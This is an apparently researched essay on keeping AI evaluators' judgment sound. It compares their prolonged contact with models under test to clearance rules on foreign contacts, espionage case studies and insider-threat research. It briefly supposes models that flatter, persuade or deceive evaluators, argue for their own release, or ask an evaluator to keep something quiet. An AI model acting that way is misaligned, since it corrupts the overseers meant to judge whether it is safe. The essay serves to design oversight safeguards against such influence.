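These rates can't be converted directly into a risk per evaluator. If each conversation independently carried a 0.048% chance of a distorted belief, someone with 2,000 conversations would face a risk of 1 − 0.99952²⁰⁰⁰, or about 62%. The risk for most people is presumably far lower, because the affected conversations cluster among a small number of users, as they do in the logs of Moore and colleagues. Sharma and colleagues could examine only single conversations, so they couldn't tell whether the same people kept appearing or whether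 their risk rose over months. Anthropic also notes that it sees only snapshots and cannot directly confirm harm.

The study also left out the conversations most like a red-teamer's. An initial filter removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, and a tester posing as a criminal would appear to show it.

The effects of exposure are also hard to separate from vulnerability in these cases. Millar had post-traumatic stress disorder before he used ChatGPT. Brooks was sleeping badly and smoking cannabis compulsively by the end. Lemoine had believed in souls long before he met LaMDA. Heavy use may also be a symptom, since a person in a manic state sleeps less and has more hours to talk. If so, a record of 14 hours a day is a good reason to check on someone, but it doesn't show that cutting the hours would have kept them well.

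An AI company could separate these explanations better than outsiders can by enrolling all its testers before their first session and randomly assigning them to more or less contact with the model. Moore and colleagues ask developers to share anonymized data on borderline episodes as well as confirmed harm. For testers, the borderline episodes would be more useful, because a tester's judgment of a model can go wrong long before the tester needs medical care.

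### The strain of red-teaming

Most of what researchers know about red-teamers' psychology concerns distress. *When Testing AI Tests Us* distinguishes red-teamers, who help create harmful material, from content moderators, who review material that others have made. A red-teamer testing whether a model will write racist propaganda, for example, may have to adopt a white supremacist's views and coded language, record the result, and start again. Red-teamers have reported guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts, constant alertness to threats, and moral injury, which is lasting distress over having done or witnessed something that violates one's values.

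To explain how someone could feel guilty about what she typed to a machine, the paper cites a virtual version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which researchers asked people to give electric shocks to a computer-generated learner. Participants knew the learner wasn't real but still showed physical signs of stress, and some stress remained when they communicated with her only by text. A tester may therefore know that a model is a machine and still not react to it as one.

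The paper compares red-teamers with members of four other professions. Like red-teamers, actors take on harmful characters, and they have exercises for leaving a role. Therapists have to come to terms with their part in harm that may follow from their work. Conflict photographers document terrible things, and content moderators review them repeatedly. These parallels help explain the strain and suggest ways to relieve it, but workers in these four jobs don't certify that the source of the strain is safe.

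No finding in the paper links distress to wrong verdicts, though a distressed tester might rush through the worst categories and miss something. Crowdworkers whom Anthropic surveyed after red-teaming felt positive about the task, but other testers have described a deep emotional toll. A company that looked only for distress would have overlooked Brooks during his first days with ChatGPT, when he was flattered and excited.

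Confidentiality makes these cases harder to study. Gillespie and colleagues explain that employees may be unable to refuse red-teaming assignments or raise concerns publicly without breaching their agreements, and that outsiders can rarely observe commercial teams. Lemoine's case became widely known because he broke Google's rules, and the public would probably never hear about a tester whose judgment shifted but who followed the rules.

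The same rules could also prolong an episode. Brooks recovered by taking his theory to another chatbot, and Alary by sending his files to strangers. A tester with an unreleased model usually can't show her transcripts to anyone outside the company, so the company has to provide someone inside who has not worked with the model and is free to read them.

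## Security clearance decisions and foreign-contact reporting

Lemoine's and Brooks's cases came to light after their beliefs had changed. American security officials have to act earlier. They judge whether an employee's ties to people abroad could lead her to give away government secrets, both before she sees those secrets and at intervals afterwards. This process, called adjudication, has detailed rules about which relationships matter, which ones an employee must report and when they should disqualify her from access. An AI company could borrow from these rules to regulate its evaluators' contact with a model, but the rules set no limit on hours of contact.

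### How Guideline B works

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Security Executive Agent Directive 4* (2017), or SEAD 4, contains the 13 guidelines that federal agencies apply to people who need a clearance. Under Guideline B, which covers foreign influence, a person's foreign contacts and financial interests are a concern if they divide her loyalties or could be used to manipulate, tempt or coerce her into helping a foreign interest. Officials also consider which country is involved, particularly whether it tries to get secrets from Americans or has links to terrorism.

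Nine conditions can count against an applicant. One is contact with a relative, friend or colleague who lives abroad or holds foreign citizenship, if that contact creates a heightened risk of manipulation or pressure. Another is sharing a home with someone of any citizenship who creates such a risk. Five others are substantial property or business interests abroad, ties that might make her want to help a foreign person or country by handing over secrets, unauthorized association with anyone connected to a foreign intelligence service, conduct that could expose her to pressure, and failure to report a foreign association. The last two are counterintelligence reports suggesting that her access is too risky and signs that foreign nationals are trying to make her more vulnerable.

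Six conditions can count in her favor. Her relatives' country and jobs may make it unlikely that she will ever have to choose between them and the United States. Her loyalty to them may be slight, or her ties to the United States so deep that officials can expect her to put American interests first. Her contact with foreigners may be casual and infrequent, or part of her official work. She may have reported it promptly. Her financial interests abroad may be too small or routine to give anyone leverage over her.

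The frequency of contact appears in only one of these 15 conditions, which treats infrequent contact as a reason for leniency. An applicant can also fail without any contact. ClearanceJobs, a website for people with clearances, describes a contractor's employee who was unable to get a Top Secret clearance because she was related to a foreign dictator, although she had changed her name and was not in touch with the family.

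Officials once gave more weight to the mere existence of a foreign tie. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Adjudicative Guidelines for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Information* (1998) listed a close relative's foreign citizenship as a possible ground for refusal in itself, whereas SEAD 4 requires contact that creates a heightened risk. But in *ADP Case No. 17-01398*, the administrative judge Murphy calls heightened risk a relatively low standard, met by any risk above the normal one of having a relative who lives under a foreign government, so the change is smaller than it looks. The case concerned a woman who spoke about twice a month with her father-in-law, a retired senior Afghan diplomat. Murphy found a heightened risk but ruled in her favor, largely because the father-in-law had retired to the United States and she had lived there since she was 12.

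After going through the conditions, officials make what SEAD 4 calls a whole-person judgment, based on everything reliable they know about the applicant, good and bad. The directive lists nine factors for weighing her conduct, including how recent and frequent it was, whether she acted voluntarily, her motives, and whether anyone could use it to put pressure on her. If a concern arises about someone who already has a clearance, officials also consider whether she reported it herself and answered questions truthfully. They can attach a warning to an approval, or approve her as an exception if specific measures would control the risk, but they must refuse clearance if they are still in doubt.

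The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center's *Adjudicative Desk Reference* (2014), a job aid for the officials who make clearance decisions, explains that neither it nor the guidelines contain specific thresholds for approval, because human behavior is too complex. But it calls for precise evidence. An investigator should write "twice a week" instead of "frequently", and when reporting a colleague's opinion that someone is irresponsible, should include examples of what that person did.

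### Two applicants with families in Iraq

A contractor's employee who faces refusal of a clearance can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals. In two of these hearings, one man won and the other lost, although both were born in Iraq, became American citizens in 2019, wanted to work for a defense contractor, kept in regular touch with relatives in Iraq and represented themselves.

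In *ISCR Case No. 24-02253* (2026), Judge Foreman denied a clearance to a 35-year-old man who had fled Iraq in 2013 after an armed militia threatened him. He came to the United States as a refugee and bought a house, but in 2023 he sold it and moved back to Iraq with his family. He was working for a British company that manages an airport and had applied to be a linguist for a contractor. He had accepted money from his father and borrowed from his father-in-law, kept his main bank account in Iraq, and was in touch with his parents and siblings every week. He did not let his children tell anyone they were American.

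He admitted every allegation, and Foreman rejected the government's further claim that living in Iraq showed a preference for that country. The deciding issue was his vulnerability to pressure. Armed groups in Iraq target Americans, especially contractors' staff, and his precautions showed that he knew this. Foreman could not be confident that the man would put American interests first if someone threatened his wife, children, parents or siblings.

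In some ways the other man's ties were more worrying. *ISCR Case No. 24-01181* (Loughran, 2025) describes a 54-year-old whose brother was a senior official in the Kurdistan Regional Government, which runs part of northern Iraq. The man himself had worked for a Kurdish media company until 2020, met senior Kurdish leaders through his job, and visited Iraq in 2024. By contrast, the parents of the man Foreman turned down were a retired teacher and a retired journalist.

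The man's record decided the case. In 2003 and 2004 he had worked as a linguist for American forces in Iraq, in dangerous conditions, and they had trusted him with more sensitive information than most linguists received. Members of his old unit were still in touch with him 20 years later. He testified that nobody could use his family to make him reveal secrets. Under the rulings of the office's Appeal Board, such a promise has little value by itself, but it carries weight if independent evidence shows that the person followed security rules under dangerous conditions while contributing significantly to national security. Loughran found that the man met this test.

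The amount of contact cannot explain why the outcomes differed. The man's service may explain only part of the difference, because he also lived in the United States, out of reach of the armed groups that worried Foreman, and different judges decided the two cases.

An applicant can be refused a clearance without being at fault. In *ISCR Case No. 19-03497*, Coacher (2022) turned down an engineer who had enlisted in the US Army and received 11 awards from her employer. Her parents lived in China, she spoke with them by video at least once a week, and her mother worked at a Chinese military hospital. Coacher wrote that there was "no reason to question" her loyalty, but thought that the Chinese government could put pressure on her through her parents. By contrast, Tuider (2018) accepted that an applicant's family in Iraq did not rule out a clearance, but refused him one for using tricks to pass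 a polygraph and for releasing sensitive information.

Judges must also put in writing what they know about the foreign government involved. In January 2026, a judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals ruled in favor of an applicant. In April, the Appeal Board sent the case back and told the judge to state explicitly the nature of the foreign government and its history of gathering intelligence.

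### Candor in 20,514 decisions

Individual decisions can show how a judge reasoned, but not how often a given concern leads to refusal. Miller (2018), of Carnegie Mellon University's National Insider Threat Center, collected the same office's decisions from November 1996 to December 2016 for *Data Analysis of Security Clearance Appeal Decisions*. The 20,514 cases include both first hearings and appeals. Miller recorded which guidelines each case involved and whether the applicant won. He also added details such as age, military service and lying on the application, mostly by hand and for only some of the cases. About two thirds of the applicants lost.

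Foreign influence came up in 17% of cases and money problems in 52%. Miller then measured how strongly each guideline correlated with the outcome. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and −1 would mean that every applicant with that concern lost and everyone else won. The correlation was −0.08 for foreign influence and −0.31 for personal conduct, the guideline that covers dishonesty and rule-breaking.

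Lying affected the outcome more than any guideline did. In a sample of 5,043 cases, 56% of applicants had knowingly given false information on the form or to an investigator, 9% had successfully rebutted an accusation of doing so, and 35% had faced no such accusation. Miller's logistic regression put the probability of winning at about 5% for applicants who had lied (odds of 0.053 to 1), about 41% for those who faced no accusation (13.4 times those odds), and about 58% for those who rebutted one (25.8 times). The last group may have done best because the accusation had been the main thing against some of them.

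These figures show how judges ruled, but they are weak evidence about whether liars are dangerous. Miller relied on the judges' decisions to identify who had lied, so when a judge refused someone a clearance for lying, the evidence of the lie came from that same decision. Miller also chose the sample to highlight the effect of lying, so it isn't representative. The paper is a draft, and a few of its percentages don't match its counts.

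The country made a large difference too. Among applicants with ties to a single country, 36% won if the country was Iran, 37% if China and 34% if Russia, compared with 69% for Taiwan and 76% for India. Iraq was at 74%, though from only 46 cases. Miller did not adjust for other differences between these applicants, but the pattern fits Guideline B's instruction to consider whose interests lie behind a tie. Under that instruction, a weekly call to a mother in Beijing can raise more concern than a weekly call to a mother in Delhi.

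### Which contacts cleared staff must report

Officials can judge only the foreign ties they know about, so cleared staff have a duty to report them. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Security Executive Agent Directive 3* (2017), or SEAD 3, applies to almost everyone who has access to classified information or holds a sensitive post, apart from some elected officials and judges. A rule published in the Federal Register (2020) put the duty into effect for all cleared contractor employees.

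Staff must report any unofficial contact with a known or suspected foreign intelligence service. They must also report any contact in which they exchange personal information with a foreign national, and any continuing association with a foreign national that involves affection, personal obligation or intimacy. These rules apply whether they met in person or online. Casual contact in public is exempt, and each agency makes its own rules for contact that is part of the job.

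Clearance holders must report a planned association with a foreign national before it begins, and an unplanned one as soon as possible afterwards. They need to report again only if the nature of the relationship changes significantly. A report covers the other person's name, citizenship and occupation, the kind of relationship and its current status, and how long and how often the two have been in contact. Officials therefore record the amount of contact, but it does not trigger the duty to report. The exception is that people with Top Secret access must report a foreign roommate after 30 days.

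Cleared staff must also report attempts to get classified information out of them and certain worrying behavior by cleared colleagues, such as heavy drinking, unexplained wealth or an unwillingness to follow security rules. Agencies must analyze these reports. Anyone who fails to report a contact can lose their clearance, even if the contact was harmless.

The main difficulty is knowing which contacts to report. ClearanceJobs' *Has the Definition of a Reportable Foreign Contact Changed* (2019) points out that a bond of affection is somewhat subjective. Some intelligence agencies had earlier required staff to report even passive social media connections with foreign nationals, a rule the article describes as arguably excessive but at least clear. The duty to report any exchange of personal information is too broad, since it arguably covers two parents who swap phone numbers at a school gate.

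Agencies were also slow to adopt the rules. SEAD 3 took effect in June 2017, but the State Department did not put its version into force until January 21, 2022, according to The Foreign Service Journal's *New Contact Reporting Requirements* (2022). Most other foreign affairs agencies had done so several years earlier.

### Bars on working with one country

A person refused a clearance cannot do any classified work. For years the State Department also used a narrower bar, the assignment restriction. A diplomat under this restriction kept her clearance but could not serve in, or work on, a country to which she had ties. As with Guideline B, the concern was that a foreign government might threaten her relatives there or exploit her affection for them. The assignment restriction is the closest precedent for barring an evaluator from judging one model while letting her judge others.

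Asian American diplomats in particular complained that the restrictions fell heavily on them, came with little explanation and wasted their language skills and knowledge. Andy Kim, who worked at the State Department before he entered Congress, said it had barred him from working on Korea even though he had not asked to do so. Congress required the department to let employees appeal, and in 2023 Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced that the department would stop attaching these restrictions to clearances.

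The department does not appear to have published evidence that the restrictions prevented any leak, or that ending them caused one. The harm they did was easier to see, because the staff they kept away from a country were often the ones who understood it best. An AI company with similar restrictions would have the same problem, and it could repeat the unfairness if it restricted people it assumed to be susceptible, such as those who live alone, instead of judging them by what they had done.

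### What adjudication records can prove

Hearing decisions are good evidence of how officials reason about influence, but poor evidence of whether they are right. An applicant who is refused clearance never gets access to the secrets, so nobody finds out whether she would have kept them. Suppose judges turned down 100 people because of relatives abroad. The rule would have needlessly excluded 99 of them if only one would have given in to pressure, and 60 if 40 would have, but the published decisions would look the same in both cases.

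The later conduct of people who win clearances could in principle provide some evidence, but the decisions do not record it. Miller's collection also contains very few cases of the harm that the system exists to prevent. None involved the guideline on allegiance to the United States, and only two involved anything like spying, both closer to industrial espionage. Miller puts the government's denial rate at about 2.5% a year, and these hearings come from that small contested group, so they leave out nearly everyone whose foreign contacts caused no difficulty.

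Reporting has a similar gap. SEAD 3 makes officials responsible for monitoring whether the requirements work, but they cannot tell from the number of reports how many contacts went unreported. An employee already recruited by a foreign service has the strongest reason to stay silent. The threat of punishment has limits even for ordinary applicants. False statements on the clearance form can bring up to five years in prison, yet more than half of the 5,043 people in Miller's sample had made them or lied to an investigator.

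An AI company could avoid part of this problem. If it bars an evaluator from giving the official verdict, it can still ask her to write one, seal it, and later compare it with the official verdict and with any faults found after release. This does no harm because her verdict isn't used, whereas the government cannot safely give a refused applicant secrets to test whether she would protect them. After a few dozen such cases, the company would have some evidence about whether its rule was excluding bad judges or good ones.

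### From foreign nationals to models

The clearance rules mostly concern contact outside official duties, whereas an evaluator talks with models as part of her job. SEAD 4 treats contact on government business as a reason for leniency, and SEAD 3 lets each agency decide how to handle it. That may be sensible when the agency has approved the contact and can brief its employee beforehand. But a manager's approval doesn't reduce an evaluator's exposure to a model she has talked with for 600 hours on assignment. A company that copied these rules would monitor her conversations with models after work but not the ones she has on the job.

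In the Iraqi and Chinese cases, judges feared that somebody would threaten an applicant's relatives and that the applicant, knowing about the threat, might give in. A model under test usually has no such hold over an evaluator, and is more likely to change what she believes or how much she wants it to pass. This weakens the case for relying on candor. Honest answers can reveal what a person has to hide, but an evaluator who has sincerely accepted a bad argument will answer every question truthfully and still be wrong.

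A company also should not copy the rule that any doubt leads to refusal. The government can often hire another linguist, but an evaluator's replacement may make more mistakes than she would. A company in doubt could keep the evaluator and add a fresh reviewer. SEAD 4 similarly lets officials approve a person as an exception, with measures to control the specific risk.

Most of the other elements have a workable counterpart.

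| Rule for cleared staff | Counterpart for an evaluator | Where the information would come from |
|---|---|---|
| The foreign country's record of spying and coercion | The model's tested ability and tendency to persuade, flatter or deceive | The company's own evaluations |
| Contact that creates a heightened risk | Conversations the test does not require, such as asking the model for personal advice | Work logs, and her own report for private accounts |
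| Bonds of affection or obligation | Distress at losing the model, or reluctance to record its faults | Interviews, and comparison of her ratings with a colleague's |
| Casual and infrequent contact | Short or scripted tests | Work logs |
| Attempts to get classified information | Messages in which the model argues for its own release or asks her to keep something quiet | Automatic search of the logs |
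| A significant change in a relationship | A move from technical questions to personal ones, or the start of private use | Work logs and her own report |
| A record of resisting pressure | Past verdicts against models she liked, which later testing confirmed | Earlier reports |

A record of resisting pressure may be the most useful of these. Many evaluators would say that a model could not sway them, but by the Appeal Board's reasoning, that statement alone is worth little. The company has better reason to trust an evaluator who has worked closely with three models and recommended delaying two of them for faults that others then reproduced. A new evaluator would have no such record, so its absence should not count against her.

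The Appeal Board wanted the foreign government's history in writing. Similarly, to apply the first row, anyone who decides whether an evaluator's contact with a model matters should have a written account, prepared in advance, of what the model can do. Forty hours with a model that flatters and argues for itself may deserve more attention than 400 hours with one that does neither.

An AI company has much better information about its evaluators' contact with a model than a security officer has about an employee's foreign contacts. The officer learns that an employee had dinner with a foreign diplomat only if somebody reports it, and will probably never know what they said. The company's logs can record every work session word for word, so it doesn't need to ask evaluators how many hours they spent with the model or what they discussed.

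Software could search those logs for the kinds of messages in the table, but no decision should rest on a flag alone. In *ISCR Case No. 23-02606* (Hogan, 2026), an applicant's file contained an automated alert that rated him a medium risk because one of his close relatives matched an entry in a government database. Hogan gave the alert little weight because it did not identify the relative or the problem, and the applicant could not respond to it. An evaluator should likewise be able to read the flagged messages and explain them, since she may have been testing whether the model would flatter her.

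Self-reports are still necessary because the logs don't record an evaluator's private use of the model, including through another company's product, or feelings about the model that she never types. If the company makes the released product, it may also hold her private conversations, but reading them would be a serious intrusion and would probably lead her to switch to a competitor's chatbot. An outside evaluator's employer could not read them.

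The report can be short. Using a list adapted from SEAD 3, the evaluator would name the model and the product and state what she uses it for, when she began and roughly how often she uses it. She would update the report only if one of these changed in an important way. She should have to report all private use of any model she is judging. This requirement is broader than necessary, like the old rule on social media connections, but an evaluator can tell more easily whether she has used a product than whether she has formed a bond with it.

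A company can use its logs to check how reliable such reports are. It could occasionally tell evaluators that it will compare their answers with the logs, then ask how much they have used a model for personal matters at work. If people underestimate their logged use by half, they probably underestimate their private use too. Security officials rarely have a complete record to check an employee's memory or honesty against.

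Whether evaluators report private use will depend largely on what happens to those who do. The clearance system gives people some reason to be open, because prompt reporting counts in an applicant's favor, as does correcting a false statement before being confronted with it. Hogan's applicant, who won his case, had told his employer about a trip to Libya in advance and got approval. SEAD 4 also forbids officials to hold mental health counseling, by itself, against anyone. A company could promise its evaluators the same, so that someone upset about a model's withdrawal can talk to a counselor without risking her job. It could treat private use as a reason to have a colleague check the evaluator's verdict, and reserve penalties for those who hide their use.

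## Insider-threat case files and program evaluations

Hardly any of the applicants in the clearance hearings had betrayed secrets, so the hearings reveal little about people who do. Researchers who study insider threat, the risk that someone with authorized access harms her organization, knowingly or not, start instead with cases that the authorities have uncovered. They look for what the offenders had in common and which signs their colleagues missed. An AI company might be tempted to turn the results into a checklist for screening its evaluators.

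### Americans caught spying since 1947

The US Defense Department founded the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC) in 1986, after the exposure of John Walker, a Navy radioman who had spied for 20 years. The center keeps a database of Americans involved in espionage and related crimes. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) analyzes 209 of these people, grouped by when their crimes began.

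| Number of people | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Volunteered | 34 | 47 | 39 |
| Joined after someone recruited them | 33 | 27 | 27 |
| Had foreign relatives | 36 | 18 | 31 |
| Had foreign business contacts or acquaintances | 12 | 14 | 39 |
| Main motive: money | 30 | 47 | 25 |
| Main motive: loyalty to another country or cause | 15 | 13 | 24 |
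| Main motive: a grievance, usually about work | 12 | 5 | 10 |
| Main motive: winning someone's favor | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Main motive: coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Most of these people volunteered, so a security system that watched only for hostile recruiters would have missed them until they made contact. An evaluator could likewise come to favor a model that has made no attempt to win her over. Friends or relatives, rather than intelligence services, brought in 30 of the 87 recruits. Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba inside the Defense Intelligence Agency, was recruited through a fellow graduate student. That student was an American citizen, so a duty to report foreign contacts would not have covered their friendship.

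Foreign ties became more common after 1990, partly because the center changed what it counts. Its database now includes more people who broke export controls or acted as unregistered foreign agents, crimes that usually involve contacts abroad. Herbig also does not compare the people in the database with loyal staff who had the same access. If half of the loyal staff also had foreign acquaintances, such ties would not be a sign of danger.

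The judges who refused clearances to people with families in Iraq and China were worried about coercion, but it was the main motive for only five of the 209 people in the database, and all five began spying before 1980. Herbig notes that the Soviet bloc's collapse ended the common threat to harm relatives in Eastern Europe, and that growing acceptance of homosexuality made the threat of exposing someone as gay less effective. The clearance rules may also have helped by keeping the people most exposed to threats away from secrets, though the database can't show how much.

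The motive closest to an evaluator's attachment is the wish to win someone's favor. It was seldom the main motive, but it played a part for 22 of the 67 people who began spying after 1990, compared with 6 of the 68 in the earliest group. These people usually said they were trying to help someone. Benjamin Bishop, a 59-year-old defense contractor, gave classified information to a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student who had asked for help with her research and had become his lover. His clearance required him to report the relationship, and he listed her on the form but changed her name to a man's.

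Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow on and off from 1979, formed an emotional bond with his handlers, the intelligence officers who managed him. In March 2000, upset that they had not answered him, he left them a letter in a park near his home: "It's been a long time my dear friends, a long and lonely time". Later that year he reminded them that he was risking the death penalty for them. His case suggests that written messages can help sustain an attachment strong enough to outweigh a very large personal risk. But Hanssen also enjoyed beating the system. The center's coders also had to infer spies' motives from published accounts, some of which rely on what spies said after their arrest.

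Herbig finds it heartening that long careers in espionage have become rarer. In the earliest group, 37% spied for at least five years, compared with 18% of those who began after 1990. However, the authorities have had much less time to catch long-term spies in the latest group. The FBI arrested Ben-Ami Kadish, an engineer at an Army arsenal, in 2008 for giving documents to Israel between 1979 and 1985. A spy who began in 2005 and was equally careful could easily be missing from a database that ends in 2015.

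### The critical path

CERT, a cybersecurity program at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has studied a wider range of insiders, including saboteurs and fraudsters. Herbig recounts that Band and colleagues (2006) compared computer sabotage with espionage and found much the same history behind both. Most offenders had personal vulnerabilities, went through stressful events and behaved in ways that worried others. Their employers often overlooked broken rules.

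Shaw and Sellers (2015) arranged such findings into a sequence in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*. Their path begins with a predisposition, such as a drinking problem, a history of breaking rules or links to an adversary. Next comes stress at work, at home or over money. The person then starts to behave in ways that others notice, such as arguing with colleagues, coming in late or violating security rules. Finally, the organization does nothing or makes matters worse by how it responds. The risk of a hostile act grows as these factors accumulate, although good management or other circumstances can take someone off the path.

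Thomas Dolce, an Army civilian employee convicted of espionage, illustrates the role of stress. His mother died suddenly, and about a year later doctors diagnosed his wife with cancer. He did most of his spying in the three years before she died.

To support the model, Shaw and Sellers cite Rhiannon Weaver's unpublished 2010 analysis of a database that CERT built with the Defense Intelligence Agency. In that analysis, 78% of insiders had at least one bad experience at work, such as a poor performance review, before they first communicated with a foreign government, and 92% had by the time they handed over secrets. About 80% of offenders had also come to their organization's attention through behavior such as truancy, arguments or security violations.

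The usefulness of these figures depends on how many loyal employees would show the same signs. Most people who stay in a job for several years have a disappointing review or a conflict with a colleague. If 90% of loyal staff had a bad experience over the same period, the 92% figure would be almost useless for identifying spies, but if only 30% did, it would be quite informative. The increase from 78% to 92% is also hard to interpret, because anyone is likely to have more setbacks over time.

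A database of caught spies can also overrepresent the traits that investigators look for. Suppose that 20 of 100 spies are in debt, and that investigators, who look closely at people's finances, catch half of those 20 but only a quarter of the other 80. They catch 30 spies, 10 of whom are in debt. The database would then show a third of spies in debt, as Herbig's does, although the true share in this example is a fifth.

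Hindsight adds to the problem because anyone who reads a case file already knows the outcome. Shaw and Sellers acknowledge that reviews after the event often create a false impression of obvious warnings, and that the ability to predict insider acts is not well established. Yet they also write that the Washington Navy Yard would probably have been safe if officials had seen police records on Aaron Alexis, a contractor's employee who killed 12 people there in 2013. Those records described violence and psychiatric problems, but we can't tell whether they would have justified keeping him out without knowing how many other employees had similar records and never hurt anyone.

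The last step of the path, a bad response by the organization, is especially prone to hindsight bias. Shaw and Sellers count inaction, overly aggressive investigation and abrupt dismissal as bad responses. Whatever an organization did before an attack failed to prevent it, so a researcher who knows the outcome can find a bad response in almost every case. In *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security*, Shaw says practitioners played a critical role in the model's later development. They can judge whether it fits the cases they have handled, but in most of those cases somebody had already raised a concern.

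A fairer test would mix the files of known offenders with those of similar employees who did nothing wrong, remove the outcome from each file, and ask analysts to identify the offenders. An AI company could prepare for such a test by keeping the same records on all its evaluators from the start, including those whose verdicts later turn out to be correct.

Some practical advice from the case files does not depend on predicting who will offend. The Software Engineering Institute's *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* tells organizations to log what employees do online and to deactivate their computer access when they leave. Deactivating an account protects the system whether or not the former employee would have misused it. One case also suggests that companies should be careful about how they disqualify an overseer. A chief information officer had misused his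 position to monitor other executives' messages. Years after the company fired him, he launched hacking attacks on it, and he later said his motive was the rude and humiliating way security staff had treated him. An evaluator who has done nothing wrong would have much better grounds for resentment if her company barred her from judging one model and treated the bar as an accusation.

### How Ames, Hanssen and Montes got past the controls

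Aldrich Ames worked for the CIA and sold secrets to Moscow from 1985 until his arrest in 1994, making more than $1 million. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) notes that he passed lie detector tests during his career. He also kept his access to secrets despite a long record of alcohol-related violations from before and after he joined the agency.

In 1985 Montes and her recruiter secretly flew to Cuba by way of Madrid and Prague, and their training there included practice polygraph tests. She went on to become the Defense Intelligence Agency's top official on Cuba and sent reports to Havana for 17 years, until the FBI arrested her in September 2001. Shaw and Sellers list signs that look suspicious now, including that she had traveled widely, alienated colleagues in her field and reportedly walked out of an urgent Pentagon meeting during a crisis. This behavior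 would have seemed much more ambiguous to someone who did not know she was a spy, since plenty of loyal analysts are difficult to work with.

Hanssen was an agent of the FBI, the agency responsible for catching spies in the United States. He hacked into his supervisor's computer to get sensitive information, and he remained free until February 2001, about 22 years after he began spying.

Despite these failures, the controls have some value. Harold Nicholson, another CIA officer, began selling secrets to Russia in June 1994 and did not pass a routine polygraph in October 1995. The result led investigators to examine his travel and finances, and he was arrested 13 months later. A list of famous spies makes the controls look less effective than they are, because people stopped early do less damage and attract less attention. The list also omits anyone deterred by the prospect of a test.

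### Why coworkers notice and say nothing

Colleagues see a person every day, so security rules rely heavily on them to report worrying behavior, but they rarely do. Herbig describes a 1994 national opinion poll, sponsored by PERSEREC, that asked what people should do if they saw a coworker violating security rules. About half said people should report it at once. The other half would first tell the coworker to stop and give her a chance to change.

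Wood and Marshall-Mies (2003) then asked focus groups why coworkers and supervisors with clearances report so little. Participants disliked the idea of turning someone in, but said they would do it if they recognized a serious threat clearly related to security. In response, Wood, Crawford and Lang (2005) drew up a shorter list of the most serious behaviors, such as keeping classified material at home or meeting someone with known links to a foreign intelligence service. Focus groups understood why those behaviors mattered and promised to report them, but found it harder to see why they should report a colleague's drinking, absences or marital problems.

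People's promises to a focus group are weak evidence of what they would do about a friend at work. They may also stay silent for reasons that a better list can't remove. Shaw and Sellers mention fear of ruining a career, fear of retaliation and the belief that management favors the person in question.

An AI company could still learn from the shorter list. Few people would put "She seems too fond of the model" in writing, because it requires judging a colleague's feelings. It is easier to report "She would not let anyone repeat her test" or "She asked the model to draft its own safety assessment," because the colleague saw it happen and it is clear how it could lead to a wrong verdict.

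Speaking to the coworker first, as half the public would, may also be more useful at an AI company than at a spy agency. A warning gives a spy time to destroy evidence, but an evaluator who has sincerely changed her mind has no reason to destroy any, and a colleague's question may prompt her to repeat a doubtful test. The company could encourage these conversations and let either person ask for a second reviewer without filing a complaint. A formal report would then be necessary only if the evaluator refused.

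### Lessons from bodyguards, banks and the Army

Bunn and Sagan wrote their guide for managers of nuclear facilities but drew its lessons from many kinds of organization. They deliberately chose striking failures, so the guide is better evidence of how protection can fail than of how often it does.

Their first lesson is that organizations with carefully selected staff tend to assume that insider problems happen elsewhere. In 1984, after Indian troops attacked Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple, officials strengthened Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's guard against attackers from outside. Some wanted to move her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter, but she refused because she thought it would damage her reputation for treating all religions equally. Two Sikh guards then killed her, one a longtime favorite of hers and the other a recent addition.

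Bunn and Sagan conclude that leaders should not assume that people they like are trustworthy, or overrule security staff for political reasons. The first point applies well to a manager who trusts her best evaluator so much that she has no one check the evaluator's work. The advice about security staff is harder to accept fully, since moving every Sikh guard would have treated all of them as suspects because of their religion. The State Department's assignment restrictions show how much resentment and lost expertise such a policy can cause.

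The guide also warns against relying on background checks. Leonid Smirnov, who stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian plant in 1992, had been a trusted employee there for many years. In one database of thefts from guarded sites outside the nuclear industry, guards committed 41% of the insider thefts. Overseers are in a similar position to guards because the company relies on their judgment to protect it from the model.

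Requiring two people to act together is a common safeguard, but it fails if the same pressure reaches both. Northern Bank in Northern Ireland required two managers to open its vault. In 2004, thieves kidnapped the families of two managers, forced the managers to help, and stole £26 million. Requiring two evaluators to approve a release adds little protection if both have spent four months talking with the same persuasive model.

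Bunn and Sagan's most useful case for a company considering rotation is Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist who shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. For years he had defended suicide bombers to his colleagues and superiors. But the Army kept detailed personal files only at each post and destroyed them when an officer moved on. The evaluations that went with him consisted of yes-or-no answers and an overall rating, and all were positive. Removing him would have taken a lot of work, and the Army was short of people with his skills.

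A company that moved evaluators between models every few months could lose information in the same way. If an evaluator softened her reports on three models in a row, each manager might see only one lenient report and not be concerned. To prevent this, the company would have to give each new manager her past reports and any later findings that contradicted them. The shortage of qualified people would also give her managers a reason to overlook the pattern, as it did in Hasan's case.

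Another lesson is that managers should not assume people follow security rules that conflict with production or deadlines. Herbig also considers this relevant to espionage. Bunn and Sagan's examples include guards asleep at their desks and doors propped open. At an AI company, the equivalent would be a manager who waives the second review to meet a release date.

### Counting alerts and counting harm prevented

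Governments now spend heavily on programs meant to catch insiders earlier. The US clearance system has added continuous vetting, in which software checks records on cleared staff between full investigations and sends an alert when it finds something relevant. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, has examined how the clearance system is run.

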